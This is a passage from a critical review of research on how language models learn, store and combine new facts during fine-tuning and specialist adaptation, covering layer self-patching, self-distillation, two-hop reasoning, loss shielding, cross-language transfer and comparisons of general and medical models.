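where A_mem is accuracy on the trained single-fact questions at the end of training and A_gen is accuracy on the untrained questions that combine them. The time lag is

ΔT = T_gen − T_mem,

where T_mem is the epoch at which the model first recalls all the facts it needs, and T_gen is the epoch from which it answers the combined question correctly ten times in a row.

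To measure the lag, they trained the model separately for each question, for 30 epochs, using only the facts relevant to it. With LoRA, Qwen-2.5-3B took an average of 10.9 epochs to learn the facts for a chaining question and 16.9 to answer the question reliably. That six-epoch lag covers only the minority of runs in which the model learned to answer reliably. At the end of training, the model answered 32% of the chaining questions correctly. Full fine-tuning raised this to 61%, but it made almost no difference to the two Llama models tested, which stayed at about 30%.

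Adaptation in practice teaches a model many facts at once, so the main experiments used LoRA to train each model on 1,000 facts. All six models recalled about 99% of the biomedical facts, but they correctly answered only 8–18% of the biomedical chaining questions and 5–8% of the academic ones. Using larger models or fewer facts, down to 100, did not help much.

### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues tested whether the missing information was somewhere in the network by copying activations between layers of the same model, a form of activation patching they call self-patching.

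1. Run the fine-tuned model on the chaining question. After every layer, save the residual stream at the tokens of the first entity's name, here "embryo".
2. Run the same question again, but at one target layer, replace the vectors at those tokens with the ones saved from a different source layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and check whether the model now gives the right answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers, and at a series of checkpoints during training.

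Unlike causal tracing, self-patching doesn't need a run in which the model gets the answer right, so it also works on failures.

The results form a square map, with source layers on one axis and target layers on the other. Copying a layer onto itself changes nothing, so the diagonal shows how the model performs without a patch. A success off the diagonal means that the vector from the source layer leads to the right answer when copied to the target layer.

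Before the model has memorised the facts, hardly any patch works. Around the time it memorises them, a region of successful patches appears away from the diagonal. This region grows until it reaches the diagonal in runs where the model eventually answers the question unaided, but stops growing before that point in the other runs. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch already fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of the 26 Llama-3.1-8B runs and 63% of the 43 Qwen-2.5-7B runs. Without patching, the models could answer at that moment in only 12% and 5% of these runs, respectively.

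The next table shows accuracy on biomedical chaining questions after training on 1,000 facts. In step-by-step prompting, the model is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. The irrelevant patch uses the activation from an unrelated question.

| Model | No patch | Step-by-step prompting | Irrelevant patch | Best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
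| Qwen-2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

### The proposed cause

The patches that worked best took activations from early or late layers and put them into middle layers. Patches into the last layers had no effect, presumably because processing had by then shifted to the last token of the question.

Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in the wrong layers for reasoning, a problem they call knowledge-circuit misalignment. Fine-tuning writes a new fact into early or late layers, where it is easy to use for direct recall, but multi-step reasoning happens in the middle layers. Once the model can recall the fact, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact into the middle layers.

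The patching results are good evidence that the model contains useful information about the fact. Patching at the entity's name recovered 64% of the answers in about 500 failed runs, compared with 14% for a random token. Activations from the single-fact question also worked in much the same layer pairs as activations from the chaining question (a correlation of 0.80), so the effect isn't due to how the chaining question is worded.

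But Dai and colleagues call the 50.4% an oracle upper bound. For each question, they tried every layer pair and counted a success if any pair gave the right answer, which requires already knowing that answer. The comparison with irrelevant patches is also uneven, because they copied those only into the layer each came from. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so the irrelevant patch had 36 chances per question and the self-patch had 1,296. Some of the difference must come from the extra attempts, and a fairer control would have tried unrelated activations in all 1,296 pairs.

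Even with this advantage, the best patches closed only about 38 of the 87 percentage points between Qwen-2.5-7B's recall of the facts (99.6%) and its use of them. On the academic questions, they raised its accuracy from 6.8% to only 31.0%.

The result for step-by-step prompting probably understates what the models could do. Once the model writes down "IGFBP3", the chaining question becomes two questions it can answer almost perfectly, so 39.0% is surprisingly low. Dai and colleagues marked any output without the label "Answer:" as wrong. The same kind of prompt also cut Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on intersection questions from 77.4% to 39.8%. Fifty epochs of training on short answers may have made the model bad at following such prompts.

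### Training the middle layers to match the late ones

If facts are stuck in late layers, it should help to train the middle layers to hold the same information. Dai and colleagues do this with layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), which adds a second term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

L = L_answer + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(middle) − sg[hᵢ(late)]‖² / ‖hᵢ(late)‖².

Here n is the number of tokens in the entity's name, and hᵢ is the residual stream at the i-th token, taken after a layer halfway up the network (the middle vector) and after one three quarters of the way up (the late vector). The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the late vector fixed as a target, so training pulls the middle vector towards it. Dividing by the size of the late vector makes λ, the weight of the new term, comparable across models. The method needs no chaining questions in training and no patches afterwards.

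With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen-2.5-3B. The gains in Llama were smaller, from 8.9% to 10.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The method beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 paired runs and barely affected recall. The effect is real, but every model still got more than 80% of the chaining questions wrong.

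The LRSD results also count somewhat against the diagnosis that late storage is the main obstacle. Training made the middle and late vectors nearly identical, even on the chaining questions. The squared distance between them fell to about a thousandth of the late vector's squared size. If late storage were the main obstacle, removing it this thoroughly should have helped much more. Some of the shortfall may be because one fixed pair of layers does not suit every fact.

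In pilot runs on Qwen-2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 towards layer 27 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 18.7%, but pulling it towards the earlier layer 11 also raised accuracy, to 15.9%. The second result fits the finding that early activations can help when moved to the middle layers. It could also mean that the benefit comes from making layers represent an entity in the same way, wherever the fact is stored.

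### Wrong place or wrong form?

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) provide independent evidence that the place matters. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, they taught OLMo-7B invented facts that it had to combine with things it already knew. In one set, the new fact is the first step. For example, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and should infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In a second set, the new fact is the second step. The model learns who the mayor of Tokyo is, and is then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

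They then froze some layers during training, so the model had to store the new facts in the other layers. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best and an untrained model scores about 9.

| Layers frozen | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

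The model recalled the facts perfectly in all three cases. So a model can recall a fact equally well from early or late layers, but early storage supports using the fact as a first step and late storage supports using it as a second. This matches the enrichment and recall pathways described earlier. It partly disagrees with Dai and colleagues, because late storage is useful for some questions. Dai and colleagues' scan would have missed the late storage because it patched only the first entity's name, while Feng and colleagues found the late storage at the last token of the prompt.

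A model can store facts in the right layers and still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on invented marriages and birthplaces, then asked where a person's spouse was born. They forced the marriages into the first 12 or so layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, which is the order the question requires. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed at chance. They point out that if the order of storage were the only problem, about half the facts should end up in the right order by luck. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which somewhat weakens this test. But ordinary training gave the same result in all four models tested, including GPT-4o, although these models could answer most of the questions when allowed to write out the steps.

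The same model, Llama 3 8B, did better when only one of the two facts was new. After learning an invented person's favourite programming language, it answered about 20% of the questions that also required a real fact about the language, such as who created it. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the entity that links the two facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as an input, and the internal vector that produces the output may not work as that input.

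Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar result in small 8-layer models trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The models could combine two facts if the second had already served as the second step of another question in training, but not if they had seen it only on its own. The lower layers identified the linking entity correctly in both cases. But when the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into an output, not to look up facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reached much the same conclusion, though some withheld combinations worked in some training runs and not in others.

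The remedy that worked in the 8-layer models was to run the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could look up the second fact with the weights that had learned it. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% and 84% on the two kinds of question the models had failed. A self-patch from a late layer to a middle one does something similar, because it sends the vector through the layers in between a second time. Dai and colleagues' successes with such patches may therefore come from this extra pass rather than from moving a fact to where reasoning happens. Patches from early layers skip layers, so they need another explanation.

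Models may also lack much of a mechanism for reasoning with the facts. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested general models trained from scratch on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, had barely begun to answer it without writing out the steps, and they lost most of that ability when 500 tokens of background text were added. This would help explain why half the chaining questions could not be fixed by any patch.

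The form of a stored fact also affects whether a model can build on it later. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each answer to a familiar question an arbitrary label, so that every place in Europe became "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They trained models on some of the places and tested whether the models labelled the others correctly. Across 70 relations and 11 models, the best predictor of success was how well a simple linear probe could read the original answer from the base model's activations (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor. Mehri and Schütze call facts active if they support such learning and inert if the model can only recall them.

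### Mixing statements and questions

A model can fail to answer questions about a fact it has memorised, even when the answer takes only one step. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on biographies until it could complete them almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people. Its accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero. Accuracy was much higher when each person's biography was written in several ways, or when the questions were mixed in with the biographies from the start of training.

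Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, investigated the reason using models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They wrote biographies of 10,000 invented people, each with six attributes, and questions about all of them, keeping the questions about 5,000 people for the test. Two-stage training used all the biographies first and then the remaining questions, while mixed training shuffled the two together. In the version of the paper they presented at a Japanese conference in March 2026, Llama-3.2-3B answered 35.9% of the test questions after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. Both models could still complete about 97% of the biographies, so forgetting did not cause the difference.

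The two-stage model did fairly well on birth dates (78.9%), which came first in every biography, and badly on jobs (19.1%), which came fourth. The researchers trained a probe to read a person's job from the model's activations on questions, then applied it to activations on biographies. In the two-stage model, the probe's accuracy differed greatly between questions and biographies, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers cut the biography down to the name and the sentence about the job. So the main obstacle was the length of the text before the fact, and the switch from statement to question mattered much less.

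The fuller study supports this. Given only the name and the job sentence, a classifier reached 81.6% of its full-biography accuracy for the mixed-trained model, but only 47.8% for the two-stage model. The two-stage model had tied the job to everything that came before it, including the birth date and university, details that are missing from a question. Under mixed training, the same weights have to work for both a long biography and a short question, which favours storing the job under the name and the relation alone.

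This is relevant to specialist models that are trained in two stages, with continued pretraining on long papers followed by fine-tuning on questions. The problem is more severe in the experiment than in practice, though, because each person had only one biography, with its sentences always in the same order, while a medical fact tends to appear in many papers and in different contexts.

### One fact, several stores

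Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model keeps one copy of a fact for all purposes. They followed 230 familiar facts, such as the capitals of countries, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, and tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the formats draw on the same stored fact, a model that can name France's capital when asked directly, and is generally competent at multiple choice, should also pick Paris from a list. In 47.9% of such cases, the model still could not answer correctly in the second format by the time it should have been able to. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

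A simpler explanation for some of these failures is that picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts the model first got right by choosing among options often failed to carry over to other formats, while facts it could already produce carried over more reliably.

In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues searched the weights directly for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed only for one combination of fact and format. In tests of OLMo-2-7B on facts about official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29–89%, and on the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format, by no more than 8%. The search explicitly rewarded sets that left everything else intact, so the results show that partly separate stores exist, but not how much of a fact's storage is separate.

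Written reasoning seems to draw on several of these stores. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the components for one format reduced direct answers in that format by 20–72%, but step-by-step answers by only 12–30%. Switching off the components for a different format reduced direct answers by at most 8% and step-by-step answers by 11–31%. A fact that seems missing in one format may therefore still be available when the model writes out its reasoning.

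These were well-known facts that appeared in many forms in the models' pretraining data. A specialist model that learns a fact from a single kind of text has had less chance to learn to use it in other formats, so a multiple-choice exam may be an especially poor test of whether the model can use that fact elsewhere.

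## Training runs on real specialist text: what is learned as training proceeds

Unlike a set of invented biographies, a medical corpus contains millions of statements, some of them already stored in the base model. The usual test is a public exam, which may cover very few of those statements. An unchanged score could therefore mean that the model learned nothing, or that it learned thousands of facts the exam doesn't cover.

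Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* by building their test from the training papers. They continued pretraining llm-jp-3-13B, an English-Japanese model with 13 billion weights, on biomedical documents from J-STAGE. J-STAGE is a collection of Japanese research papers, some with abstracts translated into English. One run used only English text and another only Japanese. Each made four passes over 0.5 billion tokens.

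### Questions made from the training papers

AdaXEval, their method for writing the questions, starts from documents that exist in both languages. Software picks out sentences that mention at least two biomedical entities. Three language models check whether each sentence states a fact and break it into a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4.1 then writes the questions and three wrong options for each, and a final filter removes poor questions. Of 81,770 English sentences from 10,000 abstracts, 3,236 became test items.

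One training sentence is "Basal cell adenoma is a rare type of salivary gland tumor." The memorisation question replaces the first three words with a blank. The paraphrase question is "Which rare type of tumor can occur in the salivary glands?" For the cross-language test, the researchers train the model on the English documents and give it paraphrase questions made from the Japanese versions, or the other way round. A model could answer the memorisation question by recognising the sentence. The paraphrase question requires the fact in different words, and the cross-language test requires a fact learned in one language to be available in the other.

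The researchers calculate the model's average loss per token on each of the four options and take the option with the lowest loss as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

Some of the questions are flawed even though they match the training text. The wrong options for the adenoma question are three other tumours also found in the salivary glands, so the paraphrase arguably has more than one right answer. Another question asks which clinical signs are most frequently observed but names no disease, so a model can answer it without guessing only if it has memorised one particular abstract. Zhao and colleagues report high quality ratings, but these come from the first author, who checked 50 items per language and used chatbots where the check required medical knowledge.

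| Question type | English run, before | English run, after | Japanese run, before | Japanese run, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 36.1% | 59.6% | 45.7% | 75.9% |
| Paraphrase | 32.6% | 54.7% | 34.9% | 53.8% |

Cross-language accuracy rose by only 3.6 points from English to Japanese and 3.1 points from Japanese to English.

If the model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know an answer, the English memorisation scores imply that it knew about 15% of the facts before training and 46% after. This correction for guessing is rough, but it suggests that the model still didn't know about half the facts after four passes. The English paraphrase score rose nearly as much as the memorisation score, so the model could use most of what it had memorised even when the wording changed. The difference between the two increases was larger in Japanese.

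The training mix partly explains this. The researchers added reading exercises and up to five generated question-answer pairs per document. The experiments with biographies showed that mixing questions with statements makes facts much easier to retrieve. Without a run on plain abstracts, we can't tell how much the model would have learned from the abstracts alone.

### Loss shielding

The loss on the memorisation sentences with their correct answers fell at first and then rose. This is a common sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on other text. Yet accuracy kept improving until about step 10,000, roughly two and a half passes through the corpus.

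Zhao and colleagues use the term loss shielding for cases where the correct answer becomes less likely during training but the wrong answers become even less likely, so accuracy rises. Suppose all four options start at a loss of 2.0, and later the correct one is at 3.0 and the others are at 4.0. The correct answer's probability has fallen from 14% to about 5% per token, but the wrong answers have fallen to 2%, so the model picks the correct one. To track this effect, the researchers divided the correct option's loss by the sum of all four losses. In the example, that ratio falls from 2/8 = 0.25 to 3/15 = 0.20. In the experiment, it mirrored the accuracy curve. Eventually every option's loss grew so large that accuracy stopped rising. For some facts, the loss on the correct answer fell throughout training.

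The measurements show only that loss grows more slowly on the correct answer than on the wrong ones, although the term suggests that something protects the correct answer. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, after training a model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens of general text. Losses on right and wrong options both rose, and the gap between them kept widening. Ni, Liu and colleagues suspect that repetition makes the model overconfident about certain stretches of text. Overconfidence alone would mostly widen existing gaps without changing which option had the lowest loss. Accuracy rose in Zhao and colleagues' runs, so the model also learned something about the answers.

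Loss shielding helps only when the model chooses between given options. When the model writes its own answer and the correct answer's probability has dropped, it may instead write something that wasn't among those options. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine written answers.

In Mousavi and colleagues' runs on updated Wikipedia articles, perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token) fell steadily, while the models' recall of facts rose, dropped and rose again. In a longer run, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights for 100 passes over just the 100 articles that the questions came from. Recall peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth passes, then sank to 20–23%. The perplexity curve showed no sign of this decline. None of the models learned much about rarely mentioned people and places, which is discouraging for specialist fields, where many subjects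 are rare.

Some of that drop may reflect a damaged ability to answer questions rather than lost facts. These were chat models trained on raw text, and their accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% in the same run. Either way, the lowest loss is a bad guide to when to stop training.

### Dependence on wording and context

Zhao and colleagues tested how closely a model's learning follows the exact text it is trained on. They made altered copies of 2,000 Japanese training passages and tracked the loss on both the originals and the copies during training. The loss on the originals fell steadily, while the loss on the copies started higher, fell for a while and then rose. The more tokens they had changed, the sooner the rise began.

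The harm also depended on the kind of change. With 8% of the tokens altered, synonyms did the least harm, even English ones. Deleting or reordering tokens did more, and inserting random or blank tokens did the most. When the researchers rewrote 40% of the sentences, changing only the syntax and keeping the original vocabulary did the least harm.

They also cut passages into four pieces and measured the loss on each piece separately. Loss was higher for pieces that came later in the original. Part of this effect is unrelated to memorisation, because any model will struggle to predict the end of an abstract without the beginning, where the abbreviations and topic appear. But the result fits what Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues found with biographies, where a model trained on statements first had tied a person's job to all the text before it. It may also explain why loss rose on the memorisation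 questions, since each presents a sentence without the rest of its abstract.

These experiments measure text prediction, and loss shielding is another reason not to treat a rising loss as evidence that the model has lost a fact. Paraphrase accuracy rose by about 20 points in the same runs. The narrower practical lesson is that varying the vocabulary of the training text probably helps more than rearranging its sentences.

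### Why facts stay in one language

Training in one language transferred poorly to the other, even though the base model was already good at both and the two sets of documents contain the same findings. Training on English lowered the loss on Japanese documents, but only within the first 1,000 steps. The improvement came almost entirely from English terms, numbers and punctuation inside the Japanese text. Training in one language also made the model forget some answers in the other, which cancelled part of the gain.

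Zhao and colleagues then tried to connect the languages by training for one pass on the English documents mixed with an equal amount of linking text that left out the tested facts. Translations from the general web didn't help, and neither did translations of scientific abstracts outside medicine and chemistry. Medical translations worked best, but they raised Japanese accuracy by only about 3 points and doubled the amount of training.

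Another approach was to rewrite Japanese in Latin letters (romanisation), which lets the two languages share more tokens. Exercises in romanising Japanese medical text worked better than no linking text, but not better than ordinary Japanese medical text with the relevant documents removed. Much of their benefit may therefore come from practice with Japanese medical language. In the other direction, from Japanese to English, a plain mixture of medical text in both languages clearly worked better than the translations.

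The reverse problem, using old facts in a newly learned language, is just as hard. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, continued pretraining an English model with 572 million weights on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In one version of the text, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones closely resembled the right one.

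| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian on facts the model got right in English |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Every mention of the subjects deleted | 39.9% |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer deleted | 48.9% |
| Full text | 59.7% |

So some facts did cross over, but much of what looks like transfer is direct learning from Persian text. The third row shows that a test can easily miss this direct learning, because the model could still pick up facts from clues spread over several sentences. With easier wrong options, the score in the second row rose from 39.9% to 49.9%.

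The facts that transferred tended to be about subjects that were very common in the English text. When a subject appeared there fewer than 1,000 times, transfer was close to the level of a model that had never seen Persian. Most specialist facts are rare in general text, so a hospital that adapts a model on English papers can't assume it will know the same facts when asked in Japanese or Persian.

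### A model that learned the language but not the facts

*MedLLM* describes a much smaller model of the same name, with 0.1 billion weights. The researchers pretrained it on general text, then on a medical corpus. Perplexity on that corpus fell from 27.3 to 13.62 (a drop in average loss from 3.31 to 2.61). Over most of the same period, accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, went from 26.5% to 26.7%. Guessing would score 25%, and with 4,183 questions a change of 0.2 points is well within sampling error. The researchers conclude that the model learned medical language from the corpus but not facts it could retrieve.

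Fine-tuning on exam questions raised the score to 33.9%, but the model reached 32.8% when fine-tuned without the medical corpus, so the corpus made little difference here too. The final model scored 58.2% on PubMedQA, which supplies a research abstract with each question, and 34.9% on MedMCQA, where the model must rely on memory. These scores aren't directly comparable because PubMedQA has only three possible answers, though answering from a supplied passage presumably requires less stored knowledge.

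The split between fluency and recall isn't unique to tiny models. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* found that clinical models matched the surface style of the target text quickly and gained factual knowledge more gradually. The split is unusually stark in MedLLM, but its training corpus was not very medical. Its makers drew the corpus from the general text they had already used to pretrain the model. For each of three sets of medical questions, they kept the half of a pool of 2 million passages that most resembled the questions. Little ordinary web text is about medicine, so most of each half must have been about other subjects. (The paper also states that the three selections add up to 3 million distinct passages, which is impossible with a pool of 2 million.) The run may therefore have contained few new medical facts.

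### Size, repetition and the choice of test

A 13-billion-weight model learned a good deal from specialist text, while a 0.1-billion-weight model learned almost nothing. *MedLLM* favours size as the explanation, but unless one of its baselines was badly tuned, its own results show that lack of capacity can't be the only cause. That baseline, PMC-LLaMA, has 70 times as many weights as the smaller model and had trained on millions of medical papers, but it scored 26.6% on MedMCQA even after fine-tuning on the exam's training questions.

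Larger models do seem to make better use of varied text. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 documents published after their base models' training data ended: computer science papers, US appeal court opinions and medical case reports. Like Zhao and colleagues, they made test questions from the documents. They compared training on repeated copies of each document with training on versions rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum questions and answers, keeping the number of training tokens the same. The rewritten versions gave little advantage to a model with 1 billion weights, but they helped at 7 billion, and the benefit kept increasing with size up to 32 billion.

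But larger models don't always gain more from specialist training. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, the 24-billion-weight model gained an average of 1.57% on German medical tests, less than the smaller models, perhaps because it already knew more of the answers. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six models on recent web text and tested them on later news. On true-or-false questions, OLMo2-7B gained 12.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B only 1.9, though they are nearly the same size. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights gained 5.1, more than the much larger Llama. Models that had seen more text per weight in their original training tended to gain less, but this is only a correlation across six models from three families.

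Net gains like these can also hide many changes in individual answers. OLMo2-7B's answers went from wrong to right on 25.3% of those questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. With only two possible answers, lucky guesses must account for many of the changes in both directions.

The two medical runs also differed greatly in repetition. Zhao and colleagues' model saw each document four times, along with questions about it, while MedLLM had seen less than half of its corpus by the last exam. But when Lee and colleagues repeated documents in small training batches, a 7-billion-weight model's ability to draw inferences from them improved for about 20 exposures and then collapsed. Adding nine paraphrases of each document extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. Large batches, which mixed in more general text at each step, prevented the collapse, and paraphrasing then added little.

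The choice of test may matter as much as either. MedMCQA may not cover the facts in MedLLM's corpus, whereas AdaXEval covers only facts in the training documents. Two tests of the same facts can also disagree. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-weight model trained only on the rewritten versions scored 42.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the originals, while a model trained on the originals scored 37.2%. But the model trained on the rewritten versions gave the exact target words a lower average log-probability (−11.99 against −10.00), which means its loss on them was higher.

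No experiment has varied size, repetition and test design together on a specialist corpus. It seems most plausible that all three contributed to the contrast, and that MedLLM's result is weak evidence of what a small model could learn from a properly medical corpus, as measured by a matched test.

Loss curves show when a model's predictions change, but not where it stores a fact. The loss depends only on the final output, so it can fall by the same amount whether training stored a fact in an early MLP block or a late one, or strengthened an association that was already there. Lee and colleagues compared the MLP weights of their 7-billion-weight model before and after training. Adding the rewritten versions changed the middle and final layers more than repeating the originals did, but changed roughly layers 16 to 24 less. Weights also change as a model learns style and vocabulary, so these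 changes alone don't show where it stores facts.

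## Comparisons of general and specialist models: do facts move to other layers?

Developers usually publish only the finished version of a specialist model, so outsiders can't track how it changes during training. But they can compare it with a general version of the same model to see whether the same components produce the answers in both.

Recent studies disagree about whether adaptation moves facts. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) conclude that medical fine-tuning made a model rely more on some of its existing components without moving its knowledge. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) conclude that fine-tuning shifts knowledge about a task to higher layers.

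### Two tests of medical jargon

Keng and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. Their test terms came from health records. The definitions task gives the model a sentence containing a term such as "aorta" and five definitions to choose from. The wrong options define similar things, in this case other large blood vessels. In the jargon-spotting task, the model classifies each term by whether a layperson would understand it. Half the terms are jargon, so guessing would score 50%.

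| Task | General model | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions (1,495 questions) | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Spotting jargon (2,990 questions) | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, overlap on definitions, so the models may be equally good at that task. The general model is clearly better at spotting jargon, mainly because UltraMedical calls too many terms jargon. The models disagreed on 565 terms, and UltraMedical called 563 of them jargon. Of those, 367 were ordinary words, such as "elevated", and 196 were real jargon, such as "dressings" in the sense of wound coverings.

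### Splitting a score into contributions

A transformer scores each possible answer by multiplying its final vector by a fixed vector for that answer. Since the final vector is a sum over components, so is the score. Leaving out the initial embedding, the score for option A is

score(A) = u · c₁ + u · c₂ + … + u · c₁₀₅₆

where u is the fixed vector for "A" and cⱼ is what component j adds at the last token of the prompt, after the model's final rescaling. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 components, made up of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks.

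Keng and Sun measured how accurate each component would be if its answer were the option it adds most to. In the general model, one head in layer 26 picks the right definition 75.5% of the time, nearly matching the whole model. They ranked each model's components by this accuracy and compared the rankings using a weighted form of Kendall's tau. This measure scores each pair of components +1 if both rankings put them in the same order and −1 if they don't, then averages the scores, giving more weight to pairs near the top. The result was 0.72 for definitions, meaning that pairs in the same order carried about 86% of the weight, and 0.59 for spotting jargon, where they carried about 80%.

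The two models share four of their top five components for definitions but none for spotting jargon. The jargon lists are too noisy to tell whether this difference is a sign of reorganisation on the task where the models behave differently. In the general model, the best component scores 61.3% and the fifth best 60.0%, each with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Keng and Sun resampled the components but kept the questions fixed, so their confidence intervals for tau don't reflect this noise.

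Removing the 20 highest-ranked components reduced both models to guessing on definitions, while removing random components hurt performance more slowly. One head in layer 17 was especially important. Removing it alone lowered the general model's score by 6.5 points and UltraMedical's by 7.3.

The cross-ablation removed from each model the components that ranked highest in the other. On definitions, accuracy fell much as before. This supports the idea that both models use the same components for definitions, though the lists were so similar that any other result would have been surprising. On jargon spotting, removing a model's own top components did about as little harm as removing random ones, and removing the general model's top components made UltraMedical noticeably more accurate. The cross-ablation therefore can't identify a shared mechanism for that task.

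### Turning components down

Keng and Sun next tried to repair UltraMedical by giving every component an adjustable weight:

score(A) = w₁(u · c₁) + w₂(u · c₂) + … + w₁₀₅₆(u · c₁₀₅₆).

The weights start at 1, and training on 1,200 labelled examples adjusts them while the model itself stays frozen. A penalty pushes weights that don't help towards zero. On jargon spotting, this raised UltraMedical's score from 53.1% to 56.1% and lowered the general model's from 58.8% to 57.8%. It barely changed UltraMedical's score on definitions.

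The procedure reduced the weights of one head in layer 30 and the MLP block in layer 29 almost to zero in UltraMedical, but left them at 0.39 and 0.27 in the general model. Both components are good at picking definitions and push towards the answer "jargon". Keng and Sun infer that medical fine-tuning had strengthened components that already favoured the jargon answer. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-3, where a LoRA update amplified directions that were already faintly present.

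Keng and Sun's explanation is plausible, but the reweighting is weak evidence for it. It recovered only about half of the 5.7-point gap, and because UltraMedical predicts "jargon" too often, almost any change that makes this answer rarer could help. A useful control would have been to leave the components unchanged and require a higher score before accepting "jargon". Keng and Sun also attribute the 3.0-point gain to 270 corrected false alarms, set against 146 newly missed jargon terms, but those counts imply a gain of 4.1 points unless other answers got worse.

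The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only one pair of models and that they had no control over UltraMedical's training data or methods. They tried to train their own medical version for a cleaner comparison, but the results weren't reliable enough to use. They also note that the splitting method measures only direct effects, meaning what each component itself adds to the final score.

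That last limit matters a lot for locating facts. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, early MLP blocks add information at the subject's name, and attention later carries it to the last token. Suppose an MLP block in layer 5 supplies the fact that the aorta is the main trunk of the arteries. The block writes this at the word "aorta", so the sum attributes none of it to the block and all of it to the head that later copies the information. Adaptation could move the fact from layer 5 to layer 12 without changing the ranking. Ablation does capture a component's effects on later layers, but Keng and Sun ablated the components that ranked highest, and for definitions these are mostly in layer 17 or above.

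Another study of UltraMedical found the largest changes in somewhat lower layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared the model with Llama-3.1-8B on 87 medical exam questions, measuring how much the arrangement of activations differed at each layer. The longest run of large differences was in layers 13 to 18. These differences could reflect style or answer format as well as facts, but they show that a ranking of direct contributions can miss much of what training changed.

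Another limitation is that UltraMedical didn't define medical terms any better than the general model, so these tests give no sign that it had learned new definitions. The comparison can show that both models use similar components for definitions they already had, but not where medical training puts new ones.

### A shift towards higher layers

Zhang and colleagues adapted causal tracing to tasks with long answers, such as maths problems.

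1. Add noise to randomly chosen tokens in the question, not to a fact's subject.
2. Restore one activation and see how much the probability of each token in the correct answer rises.
3. Add up these rises over the whole answer to get the effect of that layer.
4. Average over many questions, then divide by the total for all layers, so that each layer gets a percentage share.

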